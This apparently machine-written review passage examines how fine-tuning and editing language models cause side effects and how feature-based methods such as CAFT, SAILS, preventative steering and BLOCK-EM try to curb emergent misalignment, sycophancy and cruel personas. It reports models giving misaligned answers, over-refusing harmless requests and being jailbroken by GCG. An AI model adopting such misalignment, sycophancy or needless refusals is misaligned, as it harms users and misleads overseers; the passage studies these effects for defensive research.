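Changing one fact can imply changes to others, which researchers call ripple effects. Suppose an editor changes a model's answer for the capital of Australia from Canberra to Sydney, then asks which city the Australian parliament sits in. A model that applied the new fact consistently would probably say Sydney. The edited model may still say Canberra, because the edit only raised the probability of "Sydney" after prompts about the capital. An edit can also spread too far, for example by making the model say "Sydney" when someone asks where the Australian War Memorial is.

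The size of the spread follows from how an edit works. In its simplest form, a rank-one edit like those that Hase and colleagues made with ROME is

W' = W + (v − Wk) kᵀ / (k · k)

where k holds the activations of the hidden neurons on the edited prompt and v is the output that produces the new answer. Putting k into W' gives exactly v. A different prompt with activations k' receives the same change multiplied by (k · k')/(k · k). If this overlap is 0.05, the other prompt receives 5 per cent of the change. ROME itself uses a more careful version, which adjusts for the activations that are common in ordinary text.

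A single change of 5 per cent may have no noticeable effect, but such changes accumulate. If many edits, each with an overlap of 0.05, push the output in unrelated directions, their combined effect on another prompt grows with the square root of their number. It reaches half the size of a full edit after 100 edits and the full size after 400. If the edits all push in the same direction, it reaches the full size after 20.

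A test that starts from a fresh copy of the model for every edit can't detect this. Hase and colleagues edited each fact separately, so ROME's high rewrite scores in their experiments don't measure what happens to a model after hundreds of edits.

A general benchmark may not reveal the damage either. Boglioni and colleagues used AlphaEdit to erase many personal details from a 7B model. The model's MMLU score was intact afterwards, but the model had also lost many of the details it was supposed to keep. They tested erasing facts rather than replacing them, so the result doesn't measure ripple effects.

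Success rates also depend on how a test scores the answers. Suppose the new answer has four tokens, and the test supplies the correct preceding tokens each time the model predicts the next one. A model that gets only the first token wrong scores 75 per cent. If it had to write the whole answer itself, it would begin with the wrong token and might never get back to the right answer, so the same edit could fail completely.

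### Neurons on which much depends

Damage of a more drastic kind can come from changing a very small number of neurons. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models for the smallest sets whose removal destroys the ability to use language. They added random noise to the model's representation of a short text 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. They then set the highest-ranked neurons to zero, adding one at a time, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. (A perplexity of 10 amounts to choosing among ten equally likely tokens.)

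These are some of the results on text from Wikipedia:

| Model | Neurons set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3.9 million |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

Without its three critical neurons, Qwen2.5-72B scored zero on all seven benchmarks that Qin and colleagues tried, from mathematics to following instructions. But the effect varies a lot between models. Qwen2.5-32B lost much less, even with 45 neurons set to zero. The paper's summary attributes a rise of 20 orders of magnitude to a 72B model, but the results table shows such a rise only for Gemma-7B.

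The critical neurons are mostly in the down projections of the outer layers. They seem to be entries in an MLP block's output, each feeding one residual coordinate, rather than hidden neurons. Qin and colleagues count more than 1.1 billion neurons in the 72B model, which has only about 2.4 million hidden neurons. They also tested neurons in the gate and up projections, which correspond to hidden neurons, and found them much less critical. Setting the top 100 of these gate and up neurons to zero in Llama-3.2-3B raised perplexity only from 13.5 to 16.5.

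Testing neurons one at a time would miss the critical ones. Llama-3.2-1B has four. Setting any one of them to zero raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and setting any three to zero raised it to at most 24.9. Setting all four to zero raised it to about 1.6 million. The model evidently still works as long as at least one remains.

This matters for a behavioural mask because O'Brien and colleagues apparently selected residual coordinates too, and trained the rows of the down projection that write to them. Their selection method might even favour critical coordinates. SAE training penalises squared error, so the SAE has to reconstruct coordinates with large activations accurately, and many unrelated features may have large decoder entries at those coordinates. The search by Qin and colleagues also favours large activations, since it ranks neurons by the absolute size of their response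 to noise. Their results were the same at three levels of numerical precision, which rules out rounding errors as the cause but not unusually large activations.

If a mask contains a full critical set, ablation is misleading. Setting the selected coordinates to zero would stop the model from flattering users only because the model could no longer write sentences. Before training, a researcher can ablate the whole mask and compare the effect on ordinary text with the effect of ablating random coordinates from the same layers. If perplexity rises much more for the mask, it is worth running the search for critical neurons and taking any it finds out of the mask.

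Training usually changes neurons far less than setting them to zero does, so a mask that contains critical neurons won't necessarily ruin the model. But small masks often need high learning rates, and an overly large update is more likely to harm the model when it changes critical neurons. Qin and colleagues report that models keep the same critical neurons after ordinary fine-tuning, so a list made for the original model should remain useful.

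### Features that fine-tuning disturbs

Some changes inside a model are hard to see even by comparing its activations before and after training. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task: school mathematics (GSM8K), deciding whether one sentence implies another (MultiNLI), refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. Chopra then compared each copy's activations with those of the original model, both directly and through SAEs made for the original model.

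After training on MultiNLI, the activations in layer 22 still had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals, but the strengths of the SAE features had a similarity of only 0.56.

A large component that all activations share can produce such a difference. Suppose an activation changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99, because the first entry dominates both vectors. If an SAE represents that entry as a constant background and has one feature for each of the other two entries, the feature strengths change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of zero. A high similarity between activations is therefore poor evidence that an update had few side effects.

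To find out which features had changed, Chopra computed the main directions in which training had moved the activations. He pushed the original model's activations a typical distance along the most disruptive directions and recorded which features switched on or off most often. A language model then sorted these features into seven categories by their published labels. In layer 22, code was the largest category, with 25 per cent of the switched features after training on mathematics and 40 per cent after training on MultiNLI, although neither task involves programming.

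These percentages are 5 of 20 features and 4 of 10, and there is no baseline for comparison. If a quarter of the features that switch easily in this layer have labels about code, we would expect five in a sample of 20 whatever the training data. Pushing the activations in random directions would provide that baseline. The mathematics result could also be explained by the format of GSM8K solutions, which mark calculations with double angle brackets that look rather like code.

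Chopra also concludes that safety training affects early layers more than other training does, because it switched 30 features in layer 7 and only 10 in layer 22. But the analysis takes the top ten features for every direction it classes as disruptive, so these totals show only that layer 7 had three such directions and layer 22 had one.

The experiment used full fine-tuning and didn't test whether the models became worse at programming. It shows that training on a narrow task can change the strengths of many features while the activations look almost the same. It doesn't show that the changed features affect behaviour. Repeating the experiment with a gradient mask, and with a random mask of the same size, would show whether training fewer neurons disturbs fewer unrelated features.

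### Side effects that benchmarks miss

A standard benchmark would easily detect the loss of a model's critical neurons, but it is much less likely to detect emergent misalignment, which leaves most answers coherent and appears when a model writes freely. Benchmarks of harmful requests can miss it too. Rao and colleagues ran one of these, StrongREJECT, on their misaligned models and saw no strong signal. The models gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but their answers to harmful questions hardly changed.

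Detecting rare behaviour also requires many samples. If 1.3 per cent of a model's answers are misaligned, as at rank 64, a test with 100 answers has a 27 per cent chance of finding none. Even at the rank-one rate of 10.4 per cent, asking each of the eight standard questions once would miss the problem about 42 per cent of the time. The rate also varies with the format. Drake and Eberstadt's rank-32 model gave misaligned answers 4.8 per cent of the time with the plain text format used in training, but 2.1 per cent with the model's usual chat format.

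Fine-tuning can also change a model's manner, or how readily it revises its answers, while its accuracy score stays the same. Pinpoint tuning, for example, slightly raised Llama 2's score in school mathematics but apparently made the model less likely to correct its wrong answers.

Even a test designed for misalignment can miss differences between models if it reports only one number. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, in eight models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment often differed in which behaviours had changed. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, to separate the effects of the answers from those of the prompts. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data and checked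 for lost abilities and changes in refusal.

Researchers could use a similar design for a sycophancy correction. They would measure each behaviour before and after training, and train a control on the same loaded prompts with the model's original answers. Any change that also appeared in the control would come from further training on those prompts, and the rest would come from the correction.

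## Using features to constrain training directions

The rank-one adapters that caused broad misalignment show that limiting which weights can change doesn't limit what those weights write to the activations. Some researchers therefore use the features directly to limit which directions in activation space training can use, and leave the choice of neurons to the optimiser.

### Removing a direction

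Suppose the columns of a matrix V are perpendicular directions of length one that represent something unwanted. For an activation vector h, the product Vᵀh measures how much of each direction h contains, and

h′ = h − V(Vᵀh)

removes all of them. Take a single direction v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). Then vᵀh is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and h′ is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v.

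If the model uses h′ in place of h during training, backpropagation applies the same projection to the gradient. Suppose the loss would fall fastest if h moved along (1, 0). This step has a component of 0.6 along v. The projection turns it into (0.64, −0.48), which has no component along v, so the earlier layers get no signal to produce more of v.

A mask over coordinates can't block only v. If it freezes the weights that write to the second coordinate, where v has its larger entry, training can still take the step along (1, 0), which has a component along v. The mask would have to freeze both coordinates to block v completely, and that would leave nothing to train. The projection blocks v but leaves the direction (0.8, −0.6) free. In Gemma 2 2B, removing ten directions still leaves 2,294 dimensions.

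The decoder vectors of SAE features aren't perpendicular, so one first has to find perpendicular directions that span the same space before projecting the features out. Suppose two features have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1, 0). Subtracting each feature's share separately gives (−0.36, −0.48), which has a negative component along both vectors. Even with perpendicular directions, the projection also removes part of any other feature that overlaps with the removed space. A useful feature whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with a removed one loses a quarter of its squared length.

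### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. CAFT projects directions that represent an unwanted concept out of the model's activations during training, and the model runs without the projection afterwards. The candidate directions come from an SAE or from principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of activations varies most. Principal component analysis doesn't require an SAE, but one component can easily mix several concepts. With either method, somebody has to decide which candidates represent the unwanted concept.

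Drake and Eberstadt describe how CAFT reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code. With directions from principal components, it reduced misaligned answers roughly tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral Small 24B. If the Qwen model started near the 4.7 per cent rate of misaligned answers in the original experiment, a tenfold reduction would leave about one in 200.

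A large reduction in misalignment is not enough to show that a method works, however. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inoculation Adapters* that any method that stops a model from learning will also stop it from becoming misaligned, and that a method that suppresses all generalisation will look good if the only wanted behaviour is narrow. They therefore use training data that show a wanted and an unwanted trait together, both of which generalise. For example, they translated bad advice about extreme sports into French. The model should learn to answer in French on any subject without becoming misaligned.

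Riché and colleagues tested nine such pairs in five families of models, with sycophancy and hate speech among the unwanted traits. On average, CAFT gave a worse trade-off between the two traits than both inoculation prompting and preventative steering. Inoculation prompting asks for the unwanted trait in the training prompts and drops the request afterwards. Preventative steering adds a direction for the unwanted trait to the activations during training. This is only mild evidence against CAFT, because Riché and colleagues were comparing these methods with one of their own, the confidence intervals are wide, and the ranking changes from pair to pair.

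In three of the pairs, a prompt couldn't elicit the unwanted trait. On these, CAFT did slightly better than inoculation prompting, which was among the weakest methods. In one of the three, the training answers were in French written in a cipher, and the model was supposed to learn the French but not the cipher. This case is hard for any projection, because a model that can't yet use the cipher may have no cipher direction to remove.

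*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that fine-tuning on a narrow subject has another side effect, leaving traces of that subject in the model's activations. CAFT, applied by projecting activations in the middle layer throughout training, reduced these traces modestly, but substantial traces remained in every model. This may be because the projection acted on a single layer, so later layers could write the information again.

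There is some evidence that it matters which features are blocked. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) uses a similar method on ClinicalBERT, a model for medical text. Blocking features for artefacts in the data improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. But blocking features that a task needs should make predictions worse, so random features would have been a fairer comparison.

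Setting features to zero during training can also have a different effect from doing so afterwards. In *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), setting four features to zero only during text generation left an unwanted behaviour at 88 per cent. Fine-tuning with the same features at zero lowered it to 0 per cent, with a modest loss in programming ability. This contrast alone doesn't show that these four features were the right ones, since further training might have removed the behaviour even if they had been left on.

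### Starting in a safety subspace

SAE features can also help choose the directions used in training. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called SAILS in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*. In LoRA's update BA, the columns of B determine which directions the adapter can write to. Ordinary LoRA has to learn good directions during training, while SAILS initialises B with directions taken from safety-related features.

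Wang and colleagues record how strongly SAE features activate on safe and unsafe answers and select those whose average activation differs most. They reduce the decoder vectors of these features to the principal components that explain 80 per cent of the variance, then make the resulting directions perpendicular to one another. They multiply the first 16 directions by 0.1 and use them as the starting columns of B. They then train the model on about 11,500 examples of safe behaviour, mixed with ordinary instructions to preserve its abilities.

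They support the method with a proof about recovering a safety subspace with r dimensions. Subtracting the average activation on unsafe answers from the average on safe ones gives a single vector, which can cover only one dimension. By their measure, the error is therefore exactly √(r − 1), or about 3.9 for 16 dimensions, however much data one collects. An SAE can make the error arbitrarily small if each concept has its own feature, that feature hardly responds to other concepts, and its decoder vector closely matches the concept's direction. The two sets of answers must also differ only in concepts related to safety.

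Real SAEs often violate the assumption that each feature has one meaning, as absorption shows. Wang and colleagues found a sign of this when they replaced an SAE of 16,000 features with one of 65,000. The share of safe answers from Gemma 2 2B fell from 96.8 to 94.6 per cent, and they suggest that the larger SAE had split concepts over several features. The proof also compares a method that can return many directions with one that can return only one, but computing a separate difference for each type of harm would give several directions without an SAE.

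These are the results for Gemma 2 9B. A judge rated answers from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 1 or 2 counts as safe. The table gives the average rating for HEx-PHI, a separate collection of 330 harmful instructions. GCG is an attack that adds an optimised string to a request. DoRA is a variant of LoRA. The last row is the version of the model that Google trained with human feedback.

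| Method | Safe answers (%) | HEx-PHI rating | GCG success (%) | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 3.95 | 34.0 | 0.411 |
| Safety prompt | 94.2 | 1.26 | 20.2 | 0.390 |
| Full fine-tuning | 92.2 | 1.24 | 19.7 | 0.313 |
| LoRA | 92.4 | 1.54 | 20.3 | 0.350 |
| DoRA | 86.0 | 1.48 | 20.3 | 0.340 |
| SAILS | 99.6 | 1.01 | 13.1 | 0.404 |
| Google's version | 98.2 | 1.00 | 13.0 | 0.570 |

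SAILS also beat LoRA in Gemma 2 2B (96.8 against 87.6 per cent) and Llama 3.1 8B (99.2 against 92.0). The improvement transferred to HEx-PHI and to the attack in all three models. But none of the safety tests includes harmless requests, so they can't detect a model that refuses too much. They also can't reliably distinguish refusal from confusion. One SAILS model responded to a question about how to smuggle drugs with a question about superheroes and a statement that it didn't understand. The paper lists this response as a successful deflection.

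The ability scores for Gemma are hard to interpret. They apparently average five multiple-choice benchmarks on which guessing would give about 0.35, so even the 9B model was barely above chance before fine-tuning. The Llama scores are more useful. The model scored 0.674 before fine-tuning, 0.670 after either SAILS or DoRA, 0.652 after LoRA, and 0.339 after full fine-tuning.

It is unclear how much the safety features contributed, because no control starts B in random perpendicular directions of the same size. Ordinary LoRA can't replace this control, since it normally starts with B at zero. Another of the paper's experiments suggests that the control could matter. Safe and unsafe answers hardly differ in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, according to Wang and colleagues, yet starting from features in layer 5 alone gave 95.4 per cent safe answers, much closer to the full method's result than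 to LoRA's.

They did check whether the features affect behaviour. Multiplying the strengths of 50 features by 2.5 lowered the toxicity of Gemma 2 2B's answers to harmful prompts from 0.42 to 0.28, and weakening the features raised it. They report no comparison with random features here either.

The claim that SAILS trains only 0.19 per cent of the 9B model also needs explaining. The settings given are rank-16 adapters on the attention output matrices of five layers, which would have less than 0.01 per cent of the model's weights. The adapters must have covered much more of the model, and perhaps not all of them started from safety features.

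SAILS also doesn't keep training inside the safety subspace. By the end of training, the directions in B had turned 41 to 54 degrees from where they started. When Wang and colleagues penalised the part of the activations outside the subspace, the directions turned only 10 to 13 degrees, but the share of safe answers in Gemma 2 2B fell from 96.8 to 95.2 per cent. Such a penalty can't be very strong, because nearly everything a model represents lies outside a 16-dimensional subspace.

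### Reversing the gradient

CAFT removes the gradient along an unwanted direction. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this alone keeps a model from learning a trait, by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on cruel and manipulative answers. The direction v is a persona vector, the difference between mean activations on answers with and without the trait, so the method needs no SAE.

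At the output of every layer, they changed the part of the gradient along v and left the forward pass alone. In one version they removed it. In the others they forced it to push the activations away from the trait or towards it. In the two-dimensional example, forcing the step (1, 0) away from v would change its component along v from 0.6 to −0.6 and give (0.28, −0.96). These are the judge's ratings for "evil", from 0 to 100, after one pass through the data:

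| Gradient along v | Cruel answers | Ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Removed | 89.6 | 0.0 |
| Forced away from the trait | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Forced towards the trait | 96.1 | 97.7 |

Removing the gradient along v had almost no effect, while reversing it prevented the trait almost completely. The same changes along a random direction made little difference. Grant and colleagues don't explain why removal fails, but a model could learn the trait through other directions, and a change perpendicular to v in one layer can still increase the component along v in a later one.

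This doesn't refute CAFT, which also removes the direction from the forward pass so that later layers can't use whatever part of it is already there. If CAFT works, removing it there probably matters a lot. Forcing the gradient isn't a practical alternative, because pushing towards the trait lowered the coherence of the answers from 89 to 31, and continuing either kind of forcing beyond one pass made the model collapse.

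Preventative steering reverses the gradient more gently. It adds εv to the activations during training and leaves it out afterwards. The usual explanation for why this prevents a trait is that the vector supplies the trait, so the weights don't have to learn it. A simple model shows that a large enough ε also makes training reduce the trait. Suppose the model's activation along v is a = 0.25, an activation of 1 would fit the data best, and the loss is (a + ε − 1)². Without steering, training raises a to 1. With ε = 0.75, the loss is already zero, so a doesn't change. With ε = 2, a + ε is too high, so training lowers a to −1, and the model has less of the trait than it started with once the vector is removed.

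Grant and colleagues observed much the same in Qwen. For the real loss, the chain rule gives

dL/dε = Σₜ (∇L at token t) · v

so the loss reaches its minimum where the total push along v changes sign. The minimum was at ε = 0.75. At ε = 2, the setting they mainly used, the loss was 3.97, higher than the 3.70 without steering, and training pushed against v. Afterwards, the model's activations along v were 7.0 lower than before training, whereas training without a defence raised them by 5.7.

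Inoculation prompting works differently. It lowered the loss to 3.36, which does fit the idea that supplying the trait leaves less to learn, and it reduced the gradient along v to nearly zero without reversing it. Removing the rest of that gradient didn't change the protection. Under preventative steering, removing the gradient along v weakened the protection without eliminating it, and the rating rose from 23.6 to 43.2. The gradient along v alone therefore can't explain either method.

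The difference matters when correcting a trait that a model already has. When Grant and colleagues continued training an already cruel model on cruel answers, preventative steering left its cruelty rating 61 points lower than training without a defence, while inoculation prompting with three alternating prompts left it only 0.7 points lower. A single fixed prompt did somewhat better on a milder version of the trait, but still much worse than steering. Correcting Gemma's existing sycophancy is a problem of this kind, though if good answers are available, one could also just train on those.

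Steering has side effects too. When trained on cruel answers in capital letters, the undefended model wrote 99 per cent of its letters as capitals, and the steered model wrote 51 per cent. The vector was meant to block cruelty, but it also cut the use of capitals, a harmless trait of the same examples, by about half.

### Choosing examples by their features

Features can also guide training through the data. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, use them to select examples for safety training and don't use them to restrict weights or activations. They first compare how often each SAE feature is active in prompts from a safety collection and in ordinary instructions. With these frequencies written as p and q, a feature's score is

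log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q))

and any feature with a positive score counts as related to safety. A feature active in 2 per cent of the safety prompts and 0.1 per cent of the ordinary ones scores 3.0, while one active in 60 and 50 per cent scores only 0.4. The formula thus favours rare features that are specific to safety data.

Li and colleagues then pick prompts one at a time, each time taking the one that adds the most new safety features per word. Dividing by length keeps the procedure from favouring long prompts, which activate more features. They select 1,200 harmful prompts this way. They also select 1,200 prompts likely to cause unnecessary refusals, and have language models rewrite them until a safety classifier flags them even though they are harmless.

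To test the selection itself, they trained a Llama model without safety training on 1,200 harmful prompts chosen in different ways. Averaged over six tests, the model gave unsafe answers to 13.1 per cent of harmful prompts after training on random examples, 12.2 per cent with those chosen by clustering, and 8.9 per cent with those chosen by features. The last figure suggests a real benefit, but deliberately choosing prompts that cover few features gave 13.2 per cent, about the same as random, which is surprising if coverage is what matters. The tests also didn't measure unnecessary refusals.

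The full set of 2,400 examples did better overall than much larger collections, mainly because it contains both kinds of prompt. The percentages are averages for the same Llama model. The harmful prompts come from TRIDENT-Edge, and WildJailbreak contains 262,000 examples of both kinds.

| Training examples | Unsafe answers | Unnecessary refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 random from TRIDENT-Edge | 2.3 | 52.1 |
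| 2,400 selected harmful | 2.1 | 56.5 |
| 2,400 rewritten harmless | 27.4 | 18.1 |
| 1,200 of each | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| 1,200 of each, features chosen by label | 4.5 | 39.1 |
| All of WildJailbreak | 10.8 | 28.5 |

The first two rows compare random and selected prompts, apparently from the same collection. Here, selecting by features hardly changed safety and slightly increased unnecessary refusals. Most of the improvement came from adding harmless examples. The choice of features did affect the mixed set, where unnecessary refusals rose from 27.7 to 39.1 per cent when a language model chose the safety features by reading their labels.

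With this approach, the model being trained doesn't need its own SAE. Li and colleagues selected the examples with an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, and the same examples also gave the best overall result in Qwen3.5-9B. General ability fell slightly in the instruction-tuned Llama, by 1.5 points on MMLU and 1.8 on GSM8K.

### When the features are wrong or incomplete

The four approaches depend on their features or directions to very different degrees:

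| Approach | Needed before training | If the features are wrong | If some are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAFT | Directions for the unwanted concept | Training loses useful directions and can still use the unwanted ones | Training can use the missing ones |
| SAILS | Safe and unsafe answers, an SAE for the model | Training starts in a poor place but can move away | Training has to find the rest |
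| Reversing the gradient | Answers with and without the trait | The trait develops almost as usual | The trait may develop through other directions |
| Selecting examples | Safety and ordinary prompts, an SAE for some model | The examples are less useful | Some kinds of harm get few examples |

Grant and colleagues tested vectors that didn't match the trait being trained. With a random vector in place of the persona vector, the model still learned 98 per cent as much of the trait as it would have without a defence, and with a vector for sycophancy it learned 95 per cent as much. The reverse worked better. In a model trained on sycophantic answers, a strong vector for evil lowered sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2. So a direction can protect against a trait it wasn't made for, but not reliably.

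To correct sycophancy, CAFT would need directions for the side effects rather than for sycophancy itself, because the training is supposed to change how readily the model agrees with false claims. The projection should stop the model from also learning to ignore good corrections, so one would have to anticipate that side effect and find a direction for it. Sycophancy and this side effect may also be hard to separate, since Shapira and colleagues found that they partly depend on the same weights.

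In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) ran the best test of incomplete features, using a penalty instead of a projection. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on bad financial advice until it became broadly misaligned, then looked for SAE features whose strength had changed. They kept 20 features that could cause misalignment when added to the original model and reduce it when subtracted from the misaligned one. O'Brien and colleagues didn't run this kind of causal check on their features.

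They then trained the original model again with a penalty on these features. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

max(0, z − z_original)²

where z is its strength in the model during training and z_original its strength in an untouched copy. If the original strength is 1.0, a rise to 1.5 costs 0.25 and a fall to 0.5 costs nothing. For features that fall with misalignment, the signs are reversed.

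Without the penalty, 40 per cent of answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned. A moderate penalty lowered this to 21 per cent. A very strong one lowered it to 2.8 per cent, but 12 per cent of answers were incoherent at that strength. Freezing the layers after the penalised one gave a similar reduction with almost no loss of coherence. The model still learned to give bad financial advice, as intended. Penalising the same 20 features also worked when the training data came from six other subjects, and reduced misalignment by an average of 93 per cent at a suitable penalty.

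Random features and features selected only because their strength had changed gave a partial reduction at best. This is stronger evidence for careful selection than most of the comparisons between located and random neurons provide, and it suggests that the causal check was useful.

But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. It also returned when they froze all later layers, so the model hadn't just learned to work around the penalty in those layers. Copying the original model's activations into the penalised layer while the model generated text removed the misalignment, so the signal behind it was already present in that layer, in directions the 20 features didn't cover. A new search found more features in that layer that could produce misalignment. Penalising these along with the original 20 kept misalignment lower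 in another long run.
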